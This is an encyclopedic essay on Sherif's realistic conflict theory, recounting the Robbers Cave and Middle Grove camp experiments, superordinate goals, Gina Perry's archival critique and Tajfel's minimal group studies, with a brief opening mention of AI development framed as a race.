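# Realistic conflict theory, the Robbers Cave experiment and superordinate goals in the framing of AI as a race

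## What realistic conflict theory claims

Realistic conflict theory, in social psychology, holds that groups turn hostile when their goals are incompatible, so that one group can gain only at the other's expense. It also holds that the hostility falls when the groups must work together for something that all of them want and none can get alone. Muzafer Sherif developed these ideas from the late 1940s onwards, and his best-known test of them was an experiment on boys at an Oklahoma summer camp in 1954. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, named the theory in 1965. Governments and companies often describe AI development as a race that one side will win. This describes the sides' goals as incompatible, and the theory makes fairly definite predictions about how such a contest affects the people in it.

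### Groups, in-groups and out-groups

In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958), Sherif used the word "group" more strictly than most people do, to mean a social unit whose members have fairly settled statuses and roles in relation to one another and share values or norms that regulate their behaviour, at least in matters important to the group. A street gang, a trade union or a company is a group in this sense, but passengers waiting at a bus stop are not.

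The 1958 paper uses the terms in-group and out-group without defining them. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961), the full account of the 1954 experiment, defines a person's in-group as the group he belongs to and an out-group as any group he does not feel part of. Intergroup behaviour is what people do, alone or together, toward members of another group in terms of their group identification. An example is two neighbours from rival towns jeering at each other across a football pitch, whereas a quarrel between them over a fence is a personal dispute.

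Sherif thought that nobody could predict how groups would treat each other from how members treated one another within their own group. A group may be cooperative and democratic internally and still treat outsiders badly.

### The argument against personality

Much of the psychology of prejudice in Sherif's day looked for causes inside individuals. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, single out two such approaches. The theory of the authoritarian personality traces prejudice to a type of character, which its proponents linked to a harsh upbringing. Theories of frustration and displaced aggression hold that thwarted people take out their anger on others who did not cause it.

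Sherif granted that a hard life may make a person's prejudices more intense, but he denied that it could explain where they came from. In a strike or a war, he argued, the most respected members of each side organise the action and choose the slogans, while the embittered or neurotic ones express themselves within a scale of hostility that others have set. He also pointed to the work of Emory Bogardus, a sociologist who measured how much closeness people would accept with members of other ethnic groups. A group's scale of acceptable distance persisted over generations, and it is unlikely that every generation had the same unhappy childhood. Children also pick up prejudices against people who have never harmed them, simply by learning to be members of their own group.

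In the 1958 paper, Sherif also used weaker evidence, a count of wars by the statistician L. F. Richardson. Great Britain fought twenty wars between 1850 and 1941, Japan nine, Germany eight and the United States seven. Sherif thought that holding a far-flung empire explained the British figure better than the frustrations of individual Britons did. He may well have been right, but a count of wars does not measure frustration, and he made no comparison that would separate the two explanations.

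Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif later generalized the point in *Motivation and Intergroup Aggression* (1970), arguing that aggression toward another group involves variables at a different level from aggression between two people, and that many psychologists had conflated the two. They did not attribute intergroup conflict to a single cause, though. Of the single-cause explanations listed in the 1961 book, Sherif and colleagues reject outright only the inherent superiority of some groups and an innate instinct of aggression. National character, leadership, economic gain and frustrations shared by a whole group might each matter more or less, depending on circumstances.

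### From incompatible goals to hostility

The causal chain starts with what Sherif called the functional relations between groups, roughly how one group's pursuit of its goals affects the other group's chances of reaching its own. Negative interdependence means that one group's gain is the other's loss. Examples include two gangs that claim the same city blocks, and an employer and striking workers, at least over wages.

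Members then come to see the other group as standing in their way. According to the plan for the 1954 study, negative attitudes develop "whenever any out-group is perceived as frustrating or as an obstacle". Members feel this frustration because their whole group is blocked from its goal, even if they are otherwise content with their lives. It differs from personal frustration, which Sherif had dismissed as a root cause.

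Hostility follows, and stereotypes develop with it. They begin as insults in particular clashes. Through repetition they become a standard picture that members apply to everyone in the out-group, and eventually accepting that picture becomes one of the group's own norms. Sherif cited the psychologist Gardner Murphy, who concluded from studies in India that being a good Hindu or a good Muslim implied believing all the nasty things one's own side said about the other. Sherif and colleagues observe that stereotypes can also outlast the rivalry that produced them, because they become part of the language. Hostility may therefore continue after competition ends, so the theory needs a separate account of how it declines.

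Conflict also changes relations within each group. Solidarity and cooperation among members increase, members' status may shift, and the group may even change its leader. Leaders also lose some freedom, because while the two groups' goals remain incompatible, a leader who makes a sincere move toward the other side risks seeming out of step with the members and may lose their trust.

Realistic conflict theory does not imply that a group needs an enemy to hold together. *Ingroup Love or Outgroup Hate* (Brewer, 1999) quotes Gordon Allport's view that hostility toward out-groups strengthens the sense of belonging but is not required for it. That is compatible with Sherif's view that strangers become a group by working together, with no rival present, on tasks that none of them could manage alone.

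### Campbell's propositions

Campbell's essay "Ethnocentric and Other Altruistic Motives" (1965) called the theory "realistic group conflict theory", a name that later writers often shorten. Tajfel and Turner quote its central hypothesis, "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict", and call it deceptively simple. The word "real" distinguishes the theory from rivals which held that groups fight because their members project or displace troubles that arose elsewhere, so the hypothesis is less close to a tautology than it first looks. *Of Badges, Bonds and Boundaries*, van der Dennen's review of research on ethnocentrism (the tendency to treat one's own group as the centre and measure of all others), explains that realistic conflict theory treats such fights as rational, because the groups' aims really do clash and there is too little of something to satisfy both. The resources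 need not be material. The Sherifs' list of what groups may fight over includes values, safety, political advantage and prestige.

Campbell and the anthropologist Robert LeVine developed the hypothesis into a set of propositions in their book *Ethnocentrism* (1972). According to van der Dennen, the most recurrent is that real threat causes solidarity within the in-group. Others are that a threatened group tightens its boundaries, punishes defectors and rejects members who deviate. Sherif had already described something similar in strikes, where strikers count anyone who is not actually for the strike as against it, and consider no one lower than the man who goes on working. Tajfel and Turner similarly observe that the word "traitor" carries more disgrace as an open conflict of interests becomes more intense.

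In Rwanda, accusations of disloyalty against Hutu multiplied as the threat from rebels grew, according to LSE's *The psychology of security threats* (2011), a summary of research on the country's ethnic violence. By the time the threat peaked, the enemy was taken to include all Tutsi civilians as well as the people bearing arms. This pattern fits the theory's propositions, although much else changes at the same time in a civil war.

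LeVine and Campbell wanted propositions of this kind to compete with those of other theories. In *Ethnocentrism and Intergroup Relations* (1970), an early chapter for the same project, they ask which in-groups each theory expects to be most hostile, toward which out-groups, and with what stereotypes. The chapter examines a different theory, that people like out-groups that resemble them, using a 1961 survey of attitudes among ethnic groups in twelve areas of Kenya. Resemblance did matter. Similar out-groups averaged 23 and dissimilar ones −10 on an index that subtracts the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones. But political alliances accounted for most of the exceptions. The Kikuyu and the Luo differed in language and descent, yet they led a party together at the time, and the alliance was reflected in favourable attitudes. Sherif's stress on functional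 relations would lead one to expect such exceptions, but it would not by itself predict the effect of resemblance.

### Real and perceived threat

In Campbell's account of realistic conflict theory, a threat that members falsely perceive has effects similar to those of a real one, increasing hostility toward the out-group and solidarity within the group. The Sherifs also wrote of "a real or imagined threat to the safety of the group". Leaders can therefore benefit from an enemy who does not exist, and van der Dennen counts seeking out or inventing enemies for the sake of unity among the most common observations in the literature. The plan for the 1954 experiment also relied on misperception, since it called for the staff to arrange frustrating situations that the boys would blame on the other group. Sherif thought that in large groups, where few members ever meet the other side, the picture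 of the out-group depended very heavily on the mass media.

The opposite case, a real conflict of interests that produces no hostility, is harder for the theory to explain. Tajfel and Turner point to decades of research in which members of subordinate groups, including Black Americans and New Zealand Maori, tended to disparage their own group and think well of the dominant one. According to the theory, competition for wealth and status should have made them more hostile. By the 1970s this pattern was changing fast, often while objective deprivation was lessening. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that conflicts of interest create hostility only when people perceive them as conflicts. But then predicting hostility requires knowing both the material interests of two groups and what leads people to see those interests as opposed.

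Later research focuses on perceived threat. The theory's successors distinguish realistic threats, to a group's physical, political or economic well-being, from symbolic threats, to its identity, norms and values, as *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme* (2022) explains. *The Intergroup and Intragroup Dynamics of Group Threat*, a review of this research, finds that perceiving a threat from another group often brings polarization and negative emotions, while fostering positive effects within the group, the pairing that Sherif and Campbell described. It is less clear how the two kinds of threat combine. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a simulation with artificial agents, symbolic threat could drive hostility when material danger was low, but became secondary once the agents perceived a realistic threat. Because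 the agents were artificial, this is still only a hypothesis about people.

### Superordinate goals

Sherif's remedy for hostility between groups was a superordinate goal, meaning one that is compelling for the members of every group in the conflict and that no group has the resources to reach separately. Such a goal can be mundane. His examples were a water shortage that affected everyone and a broken-down vehicle that hungry people needed to fetch food. The conditions closely match those that, in his account, first turn strangers into a group: a goal that appeals to all of them, and work that makes them depend on one another.

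Sherif made two predictions about superordinate goals. Groups in conflict will tend to cooperate toward such a goal when they meet one, and a series of these goals will have a cumulative effect, gradually reducing the conflict itself. It was sensible to separate the predictions, since two groups might easily cooperate for an afternoon and then resume their conflict.

Sherif distinguished superordinate goals from two more familiar remedies, mere contact and a common enemy. He expected hostile groups to trade insults if they were brought together, even in pleasant circumstances, without a task that required them to cooperate. He accepted that uniting two groups against a third works, but objected that it leads to "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". He saw more value in favourable information and meetings between leaders, provided that the groups were already working toward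 a superordinate goal. Members would then interpret the information differently, and their leaders would be freer to take bolder steps.

In an example with invented payoffs, groups A and B each decide whether to make an effort in three separate situations.

| Situation (invented payoffs) | Both make the effort | Only A does | Neither does | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prize that only one group can win | 10 to the winner, 0 to the loser | 10 to A, 0 to B | 0 each | Negative interdependence |
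| A repair that needs both groups | 10 each | 0 each | 0 each | Superordinate goal |
| A repair that one group can do alone | 10 each | 10 each | 0 each | Shared goal |

With the prize, A can improve its prospects only by worsening B's. If the groups are evenly matched, each can expect 5 on average. If A trains until it wins seven times in ten, it can expect 7 and B can expect 3. They conflict because both want the same prize and only one can win it. Wanting the same thing is harmless when there is enough for both, as with two groups foraging where food is plentiful, an example from the textbook chapter *Realistic Group Conflict Theory*.

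The two repairs differ only in the table cell where A acts alone. If the repair needs both groups, A's effort achieves nothing without B's, so A has a reason to want B able and willing to help. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed. If helping takes 2 points from a group, each ends up with 8 when both help, but a group that helps alone loses 2. If each expects the other to shirk, both will stay at 0. The goal must also be compelling to every group. If the repair were worth 10 to A and only 1 to B, B would lose a point by helping, and the goal would not be superordinate even though it needed both groups.

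When one group can do the repair alone, it is still a shared goal because both groups want it done. But A can get its 8 points without B's help, and B does even better, getting 10, if it leaves the work to A. The groups may end up arguing over who should do it. Neither needs the other, so the dependence that Sherif's remedy relies on is missing.

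## The Robbers Cave experiment, stage by stage

In 1949, 1953 and 1954, Sherif and his colleagues ran summer camps to study conflict between groups. Only the 1954 camp, at Robbers Cave State Park in southeastern Oklahoma, tested superordinate goals. It lasted about three weeks. The researchers first turned strangers into two groups, then set them against each other, and finally tried to reconcile them.

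### Choosing the boys

The researchers wanted to rule out unhappy homes and old grudges as causes of any hostility between the boys. According to The Pickup's *Let's Remember the Time OU Psychologists Turned Robbers Cave State Park*, they visited about two dozen public schools in Oklahoma City, watched fifth graders at recess and went through their school records. They chose 22 boys of about eleven, all white, Protestant and middle class, who lived with both parents and were doing well at school. None of the boys knew each other. Parents paid a small fee, which gave the researchers, in the words of their plan, "the privilege of asking parents not to visit". Sherif and colleagues then used what they had learned from teachers, school visits and interviews at home to divide the boys into two groups of eleven, matched as closely as possible.

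The boys believed they were at an ordinary camp. The researchers posed as its staff, and one observer stayed with each group for at least twelve hours a day, taking notes out of the boys' sight. Sherif played the caretaker, "Mr. Mussey", according to Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, which draws on the Sherifs' archived papers.

### Two groups that had not met

The first group arrived on 19 June 1954 and the second a day later. For about a week the staff kept them apart by staggering meals and activities. Neither group could see or hear the other's cabin, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting Robbers Cave*. The staff gave each group tasks that needed everyone's help, such as cooking a meal from bulk ingredients or hauling a canoe overland. Each group also won $10 on a treasure hunt, and its members had to agree on how to spend it.

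By the end of the week both groups had a leader, a flag and customs of their own. One group prized toughness and swore freely, while the other took to swimming naked and had built a rope bridge. They named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Two homesick Eagles then went home, leaving 11 Rattlers and 9 Eagles.

Some antagonism appeared before the staff had organised any contest. When the Rattlers first heard other boys on the baseball field, they immediately wanted to "run them off", and an Eagle used a racial slur for campers he had never seen. The boys may already have thought of the strangers as opponents, because they had been asking for another team to play since they arrived, some of them since the bus ride. Sherif and colleagues attribute this eagerness to the culture the boys came from. If the boys did already see the strangers as opponents, the early antagonism is less of a problem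 for a theory that traces hostility to competition.

### The tournament and the raids

The second stage was a tournament of baseball, tugs-of-war, touch football, tent pitching, cabin inspections, skits and a treasure hunt. The group with the most points would win a trophy, and each of its members would get a medal and a four-bladed knife. No boy could win a knife on his own, and the contest was a fairly pure case of negative interdependence. To keep both groups hopeful, the staff adjusted the points for the events they judged. They also arranged the deciding treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win.

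The day before the first game, an Eagle called Myers in the book (all the boys' names are pseudonyms) suggested making friends with the other group. When the two sides met, he started the name-calling with "Dirty Shirt". A Rattler who had missed the opening exchange because of an injury began shouting insults before he had spoken to anyone. At first the winners still gave three cheers for the losers.

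That evening the Eagles lost a tug-of-war, found the Rattlers' flag on the baseball backstop, burned it and hung up the remains. The next morning the Rattlers seized the Eagles' flag and burned it in return, and the staff had to stop a fist fight. Sherif and colleagues had planned to stage further frustrations, but after the flag burning they only needed to schedule when each group came and went.

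The second tug-of-war ended in a tie after the Eagles sat down and dug in their heels. The Rattlers thought this was unfair, and that night they raided the Eagles' cabin. They overturned beds, tore the mosquito netting and stole a pair of jeans from an Eagle named Mason, which they painted with the words "The Last of the Eagles" and flew as a flag. The Eagles retaliated with sticks and bats the next morning while the Rattlers were at breakfast, then filled socks with rocks in case of another attack. When the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers raided again, took the knives and medals, and offered to return them if the Eagles would crawl on their bellies. Staff dragged the Rattlers away one at a time. By then both groups objected even to eating in the same hall.

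Rivalry also affected the boys' judgement. An observer asked each boy separately how long the second tug-of-war had continued from the time both sides sat down. It had continued for 48 minutes. The Eagles, who had nearly won, gave a median estimate of 30 minutes, while the Rattlers' median was an hour. Every Eagle's estimate was shorter than every Rattler's.

Conflict also changed relations inside the groups, as the theory predicts. Craig, the Eagles' first leader, walked away from a tug-of-war when his side was losing and pretended to sleep through a raid. Mason, their best ballplayer, replaced him as leader. Conflict increased solidarity, as predicted, but Sherif and colleagues found that defeat sometimes set members against one another first. After losing a baseball game, two Rattlers wrote letters asking to go home, but their leader joked the group out of it and they soon drew together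 again. In other cases, the boys reunited when they joined in an attack on their rivals.

### The remedies Sherif rejected

The researchers considered several other ways of ending the hostility before settling on superordinate goals. They thought giving each group favourable information about the other would do little, because members would believe a stereotype formed during raids and contests over facts from someone else. Prizes for individual achievement might have calmed the camp by breaking up the groups, but Sherif was concerned with conflicts between groups that would remain intact. An agreement between leaders would have depended on the support of members who were still hostile.

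The case for a common enemy was stronger, because Sherif had already used one. At the 1949 camp in Connecticut, the staff had the two hostile groups join forces against a softball team from outside. Sherif later wrote that this "yielded effective results". According to Bazar, however, the peace was only temporary and the boys developed a new hostility toward the third group.

When planning the 1954 camp, Sherif and colleagues ruled out uniting the groups against a common enemy because this "necessarily implies widening the area of conflict". Bazar's account of 1949 supports the objection, although one softball opponent at one camp is thin evidence. Since nobody tried a common enemy at Robbers Cave, the experiment cannot show whether it would have reduced hostility more or less than superordinate goals did.

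### Seven occasions of contact

The researchers tested whether contact alone would reduce the hostility between the groups, because that idea had supporters among both academics and practitioners. The staff brought the groups to the same place seven times in a day and a half, and each time withdrew and let the boys sit and talk as they liked.

The first occasion was a test disguised as a game. The boys had raced to pick up scattered beans, and now had to estimate how many each boy had collected by looking at projected pictures. Every picture showed 35 beans, yet the boys tended to overestimate their own group's numbers and underestimate the other's. They jeered throughout. When a Rattler noticed that the pencils were "Eagle" brand, he dropped his, and most of his group did the same. Half an hour later the groups met again to fill in a questionnaire about each other, and again sat apart.

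The other five occasions were meant to be enjoyable. At supper the groups threw paper and leftovers. They sat apart to watch two short films about the sea, and at breakfast the next day, the Fourth of July, boys from opposite sides tried to kick each other. When the staff took everyone to let off firecrackers, a Rattler accused an Eagle of hitting him on the head with a rock. Lunch ended in a food fight, with the boys throwing rolls, balled-up napkins and mashed potato for eight to ten minutes until the cook announced cake and ice cream. Some fetched dessert, ate it quickly and went back to throwing food.

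Sherif and colleagues concluded that contact had not reduced hostility and had, if anything, given the boys more chances to express it. This is a fair description, but the test was narrow. The meetings began only two days after the last raid, each lasted between about fifteen minutes and an hour, and the adults deliberately kept out of the way. We can learn little from the results about longer contact, or about contact that someone in authority supports.

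### Water, a film, a truck and tents

The staff introduced the first superordinate goal that same afternoon. They had secretly closed a valve at the camp's water tank, more than a mile away, covered the valve with two boulders and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They announced that the water had failed and that finding the fault would take about 25 people. Boys from both groups volunteered, but each search party was all Rattlers or all Eagles. The groups met at the tank, climbed up and found it three-quarters full, then took turns working on the blocked tap with pocket knives for most of an hour before the staff finished the job with wrenches. The Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had brought no canteens.

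At supper that evening the two groups threw food again. Sherif's first prediction had held, but one superordinate goal had not ended the hostility. The throwing stopped the next morning for an unrelated reason, which was that the cook told the boys she could not make such good meals if she had to keep cleaning up after them.

The water problem also hinted at a common enemy. To keep the boys from blaming the staff, the researchers had told them that vandals had tampered with the system in the past. Nothing in the book suggests that the boys dwelt on this, but it means the first test did not isolate the effect of a shared goal as cleanly as it seems to.

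The next goal was to get a film the boys wanted to see, *Treasure Island*. The staff said that it would cost $15, more than the camp could pay. One Eagle proposed that the Rattlers pay $10 and the Eagles nothing, and a Rattler answered that the Eagles should pay all $15. They agreed on $3.50 from each group, or $7 in total. Each Rattler's share was 31 cents and each Eagle's was 39 cents, but the boys considered this fair because they thought of the cost as split between two groups. It is unclear whether one group could have raised the $7 alone, but the sum only had to look too large, because the researchers' plan allowed for interdependence that was perceived rather than real. That night the boys still sat mostly with their own group.

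After a day of separate activities, the staff took everyone to Cedar Lake, 60 miles away, where they faked a stall in the truck that was to fetch lunch. The tug-of-war rope lay nearby. A Rattler suggested "a tug-of-war against the truck", and the boys passed the rope through the front bumper to make two lines. On the first pull, the Eagles took one line and the Rattlers the other, with two exceptions. On the second, the groups were thoroughly mixed. When the engine started, boys from both groups shouted that they had won.

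The leading Eagles had just voted against sharing the cooking. But lunch arrived in bulk, including an eight-pound can of uncut meat, and the boys began preparing it together while still arguing about whether to do so.

That afternoon each group unpacked its tent and found parts missing, because the staff had mixed up the poles, stakes and hammers. The boys swapped what they needed with little discussion. Each group then put up its own tent, and the Rattlers were pleased to finish first. The exchange helped both groups but produced less friendliness than pulling the truck had. When the truck "stalled" again before supper, the boys fetched the rope and pulled in mixed lines without needing to discuss it.

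The following day they all squeezed into one truck for a trip to Arkansas, though a Rattler had first proposed sending the Eagles back to camp. On the way they laughed about the raids and sang each other's songs. Mason, who had led the Eagles through the tournament, still preferred to do things without the Rattlers, but his group followed him less and less. On the last evening the groups entertained each other with skits around a campfire, though no task set by the staff required it. Most of the boys asked to go home on the same bus. During the ride, the Rattlers spent $5 they had won in the bean contest on malted milks for all twenty boys, knowing they could have kept the money.

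### The measurements

The researchers took two sets of measurements, one after the tournament and one on the last day of camp. Each group's observer privately asked the boys who in the whole camp their friends were and whom they disliked. On a questionnaire, the boys rated how many members of each group were brave, tough, friendly, sneaky, smart alecks or stinkers, on a scale from "all of them" to "none of them".

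| Measure | Rattlers, before | Rattlers, after | Eagles, before | Eagles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices for the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% (26.8% from the counts) |
| Dislikes aimed at the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |
| Favourable ratings of the other group | 34.8% | 86.3% | 15.4% | 68% |

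The boys' ratings changed most, and their friendship choices changed less. By the end, their ratings of their own group and of the other no longer differed significantly. If the boys had ignored group membership when choosing friends, about 47% of the Rattlers' choices and 58% of the Eagles' would have gone to the other group, given the number of boys available in each. The Rattlers had come most of the way to their figure, while the Eagles were still less than halfway to theirs.

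Two of the published figures are wrong. The text gives 24.9% for the Rattlers' favourable ratings before the reconciliation, but the counts are 23 ratings out of 66, or 34.8%. The more important mistake is in the share of the Eagles' final friendship choices that went to Rattlers. The online text of the book gives 23.2%, and Sherif's 1958 paper also has 23%, but the counts printed beside the 23.2% are 41 choices inside the group and 15 outside it, or 26.8%.

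The count of 15 is probably the correct one, because it reproduces the test statistic in the book. For a change from 5 choices to 15, the formula for the test is

(|15 − 5| − 1)² ÷ (15 + 5) = 81 ÷ 20 = 4.05,

which is the published value and just passes the usual threshold of 3.84. A figure of 23.2% would require 13 choices, and the statistic would then be 2.72, too low to count as significant.

### Limits of the design

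The same formula shows that the researchers entered the total number of choices made on each occasion into McNemar's test, which is meant for counting how many individuals changed in each direction between two occasions. This treated the Eagles' 5 earlier choices and 15 later ones as 20 separate people changing their minds, when there were only nine Eagles. The ratings have a similar weakness, since the Rattlers' 66 ratings came from 11 boys judging six adjectives each. A boy who came to like the Eagles would probably have improved all six of his ratings.

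The boys were also not independent of one another. When the observer asked the Eagles as a group how long the tug-of-war had lasted, they all agreed with Mason's answer of 45 minutes, although only one other boy had given a figure that high in private. The significance levels in the book therefore overstate the certainty of the results. The change in the ratings is large enough that it might well survive a stricter test, but the Eagles' change in friendships barely passed the lenient test and might not survive a stricter one.

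The experiment also had no control group. Another pair of hostile groups, left alone after a tournament, would have shown how much of the anger fades once the prizes are gone. The contact trials partly serve this purpose, but they ended within a day and a half, while the superordinate goals were spread over most of the following week and came with a lake, a trip to another state and restaurant ice cream. The questionnaires don't separate the effects of contact from those of the goals either. The boys filled in the first one at the second contact occasion, so the period between the two questionnaires includes nearly all the contact as well as all the goals.

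The contact phase came before the superordinate goals. The researchers planned it both to test the effect of contact and "to create the possibility of communication" between the groups. The seven unpleasant meetings may have helped the later cooperation or merely delayed it. To find out, the researchers would have needed other pairs of groups that were given the goals before the contact phase or without one. They had only one pair, and measuring its twenty boys more precisely could not show how another pair would have behaved.

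## What the critics found, and what survives

Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist and writer, spent most of the 2010s studying the Sherifs' archived papers, interviewing surviving staff and tracing some of the boys, by then about seventy. Her book *The Lost Boys* (2018) is the fullest history of the camps. Perry argues that the staff did much to create the conflict they said they were only observing. Other critics have doubted whether groups need to compete before they become hostile to each other, and whether we can learn much about other groups from three weeks at a boys' camp.

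### What the staff did

Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, draws on interviews with O. J. Harvey, the graduate student who organised the 1954 camp. Harvey deliberately looked for athletic boys when he watched the school playgrounds, because he and Sherif expected them to be more competitive, more attached to a team and readier to disparage its opponents. Harvey also explained that the staff arranged for the Eagles to win the tournament because some Eagles were already homesick, and the staff feared that the group would fall apart before the last stage of the experiment if it lost.

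Sherif and his co-authors had already disclosed the fixed result, so Harvey's account of it adds only the motive. Some of Perry's other findings are more damaging. Staff supplied the matches for the flag burning and were present while boys planned their retaliation. In the Art of Manliness interview *The Untold Story Behind the Famous Robbers Cave Experiment*, Perry describes a staff member accompanying the Rattlers on their night raid and taking flash photographs while they wrecked the Eagles' cabin. The staff ignored the Eagles' request to disqualify the Rattlers. Earlier, when a boy wanted to invite the other group to his birthday party, the staff told him the others were busy, although they were close enough to hear the party.

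The social psychologist Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the camps contained three groups, because the experimenters were a group too, with far more power than the boys. The experimenters controlled the timetable, the food and the prizes. Reicher and Haslam (2014), in *Camps, conflict and collectivism*, add that adults who watched a fight and did nothing signalled that fighting was acceptable.

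Two former Rattlers told Perry about a canoe trip on which they saw two snakes pulling at a frog, and the man in the boat drew a gun and shot both snakes. By Perry's account, the group named itself after this incident. The 1961 book attributes the name to the rattlesnakes the boys kept meeting. If Perry is right, an adult who had been told to avoid impressing the boys helped give one of the groups its identity.

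Sherif never hid that he meant to provoke the boys. He and his colleagues also warned that even a counsellor's silence might influence what the boys did, and admitted that they could not eliminate this influence "in spite of all our efforts". They noted that the boys always knew the staff were the final authority. So Perry's details mostly add specifics to a problem the experimenters had acknowledged in general terms.

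Acknowledging the problem did not separate the effects of competition from those of permissive adults. The boys at Robbers Cave met both at once, and the experiment had no comparison groups that competed under adults who enforced ordinary camp rules. The closest comparison is the camp Sherif ran the summer before, where the staff pushed the boys to fight and they refused.

### Middle Grove, 1953

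The 1953 camp was at Middle Grove, near Saratoga Springs in New York State. According to Sherif, White and Harvey's *Status in experimentally produced groups*, twenty-four boys of about twelve shared one large bunkhouse for two days and did everything together. The staff then divided them into two groups, later called the Panthers and the Pythons, and separated boys who were becoming friends so that the groups would not simply grow out of personal friendships. Some boys strongly disapproved, so the staff started the new groups off with a hike and a cookout.

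The tournament offered knives and a trophy, as at Robbers Cave the next year, but the boys remained good sports. They gave three cheers for the losers and shook hands after games. When one winning team congratulated its opponents, its senior counsellor called the boys "soft". According to *Them and Us* (2018), a review of Perry's book in the Dublin Review of Books, many of the boys had grown up with the Scouts and Little League baseball. Sherif complained in his notebook about the "American sportsmanship norm".

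The staff inflated scores and disturbed one group's belongings, hoping its members would blame the other group. The boys became suspicious of the adults instead. Both groups accused them of favouritism, and one boy asked what the microphones in the mess hall rafters were for. A rumour spread that the camp was an experiment in which the boys were expected to fight. Then one of them found a staff notebook full of observations about the groups, which seemed to confirm the rumour.

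On the night the staff announced the winners, one of Sherif's team pulled down a tent, smashed some of the things inside and trampled dirt over the rest. The boys talked it over. One group swore that it hadn't done the damage, the other group believed them, and together they turned on the staff. Another staff member, who had been dismayed by the plan, told Perry that the study was supposed to be like watching a rat in a maze, "but you don't push the rat". The only serious fight was between two adults. According to Dublin Review of Books, a drunken Sherif attacked his colleague Marvin Sussman, and Harvey broke it up. Sherif then ended the experiment.

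At Middle Grove, the boys competed for a prize that only one group could win, and the staff provoked them, going as far as sabotage. Neither made the boys lasting enemies, though Sherif had expected the competition to. Perry's evidence therefore makes it hard to believe that competition alone caused the fighting at Robbers Cave, but it doesn't show that the adults could have produced the fighting at will.

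Perry thinks Middle Grove supported Sherif's theory in a way he failed to see, with the conflict being between the boys and the staff. The staff had split up friends and were obstructing what the boys wanted, so the boys had reason to treat them as a common enemy. This is a fair reading, but it came after the event, and Sherif had predicted hostility between the Panthers and the Pythons. Since either outcome could be counted as support, the theory needs a way to predict whom the boys will see as the obstacle.

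Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, defend Sherif by treating the friendly start as an experimental condition. They argue that boys who already thought of the whole camp as "us" took the contest as a friendly one, whereas the Rattlers and Eagles had no such bond when they met. The explanation is plausible, but the 1949 camp counts against it. The staff there also let the boys make friends before dividing them, and Bazar reports that the conflict still formed as planned. The boys at the three camps also came from different places, and Harvey selected for athletic ability only in 1954. With three camps and this many differences, nobody can tell how much those two days of friendship mattered.

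Sherif did publish results from the 1953 camp, in a 1955 paper with White and Harvey on status within groups. The boys threw balls at a target hidden behind a cloth and guessed one another's scores, and each boy's standing in his group influenced the guesses. But Sherif's 1958 paper on superordinate goals bases its conclusions about conflict on the 1949 and 1954 camps alone. Its readers would have counted two successes in two attempts, when there had been three attempts.

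### How far to trust Perry's account

In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) explains that she sometimes added dialogue and gestures to her narrative, and inferred what the boys felt from what adults had written about them. The archive has blacked out the boys' names. The men she found often remembered little, and she does not claim that they were representative, though she says their memories were surprisingly consistent with the official record.

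Reviewers disagreed about Perry's book, *The Lost Boys*. Kirkus Reviews praises its "cleareyed assessment" and quotes a researcher's admission to Perry that the staff "engineered events and set up misinformation" to make one group retaliate against the other. Publishers Weekly accepts that Perry found deep flaws in the experiment but calls the history "unsatisfying". The reviewer objects that she abruptly drops the question of lasting effects on the boys and spends the last third of the book on Sherif's life. Perry suggests that the massacres Sherif witnessed as a boy in Turkey shaped his research, which the reviewer finds plausible but poorly supported by Sherif's own writings.

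Some details also vary between tellings. In Perry's 2014 article, a boy called Doug leaves the Middle Grove camp after another player runs him over at home plate, while in an interview with Perry in the New Statesman, a baseball knocks him out. Perry told The Art of Manliness that Sherif always chose families who could not normally afford a camp, but the 1955 paper describes the Middle Grove boys as upper-middle-class. These discrepancies don't affect the main story. Reicher and Haslam report that the harder the experimenters pushed, the more the boys suspected them of being the real out-group. Their source is the detailed notes of Herbert Kelman, a psychologist on the 1953 staff.

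Kelman came to think that Robbers Cave was more choreography than test. Martin Tyrrell, who reviewed the book for Dublin Review of Books, largely accepts this but argues that a poor test "does not diminish the theory". He is right that the theory could still be true, but it has to rest more heavily on other evidence.

### Bias without competition

Other evidence suggests that groups can favour their own side even with nothing at stake between them. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, Henri Tajfel, Michael Billig and colleagues (1971) tried to find the least that would make people discriminate. In their first experiment, 64 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 estimated the number of dots flashed on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy which of two groups he belonged to, supposedly based on his estimates but really at random. In a second experiment, they divided 48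 boys, again at random, but supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky.

Each boy then sat alone and awarded points, worth small sums of money, to pairs of other boys. He knew the others only by code number and group, and he could not award points to himself. The groups never met, had no history and were not competing for a prize. When a pair had one boy from each group, most boys gave more to the one from their own group.

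The second experiment also tested what the boys were trying to achieve. One of its scales had thirteen options, evenly spaced between the two ends shown here.

| Option | Own-group boy gets | Other-group boy gets | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 1 | The biggest lead for one's own group |
| Middle | 13 | 13 | Equality |
| Last | 19 | 25 | The most for one's own group, and the most overall |

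A boy who cared only about his group's income, or about getting as much money as possible out of the experimenters, would choose the last option. Yet the boys were clearly drawn toward the first option, and were willing to give up some of their own group's money to stay ahead of the other group. Fairness also influenced them, and few went to the extreme.

These results are a serious problem for any claim that discrimination requires a conflict of interests. They are less of a problem for Sherif's account of hostility, because awarding a stranger slightly fewer points is much milder than burning his group's flag, as boys did at Robbers Cave. The points task also gave participants nothing to do except compare the two groups. When Tajfel and Turner built a theory on these results in 1979, they offered it as a supplement to realistic conflict theory rather than a replacement. They proposed that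 people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups and so want those groups to compare well with others.

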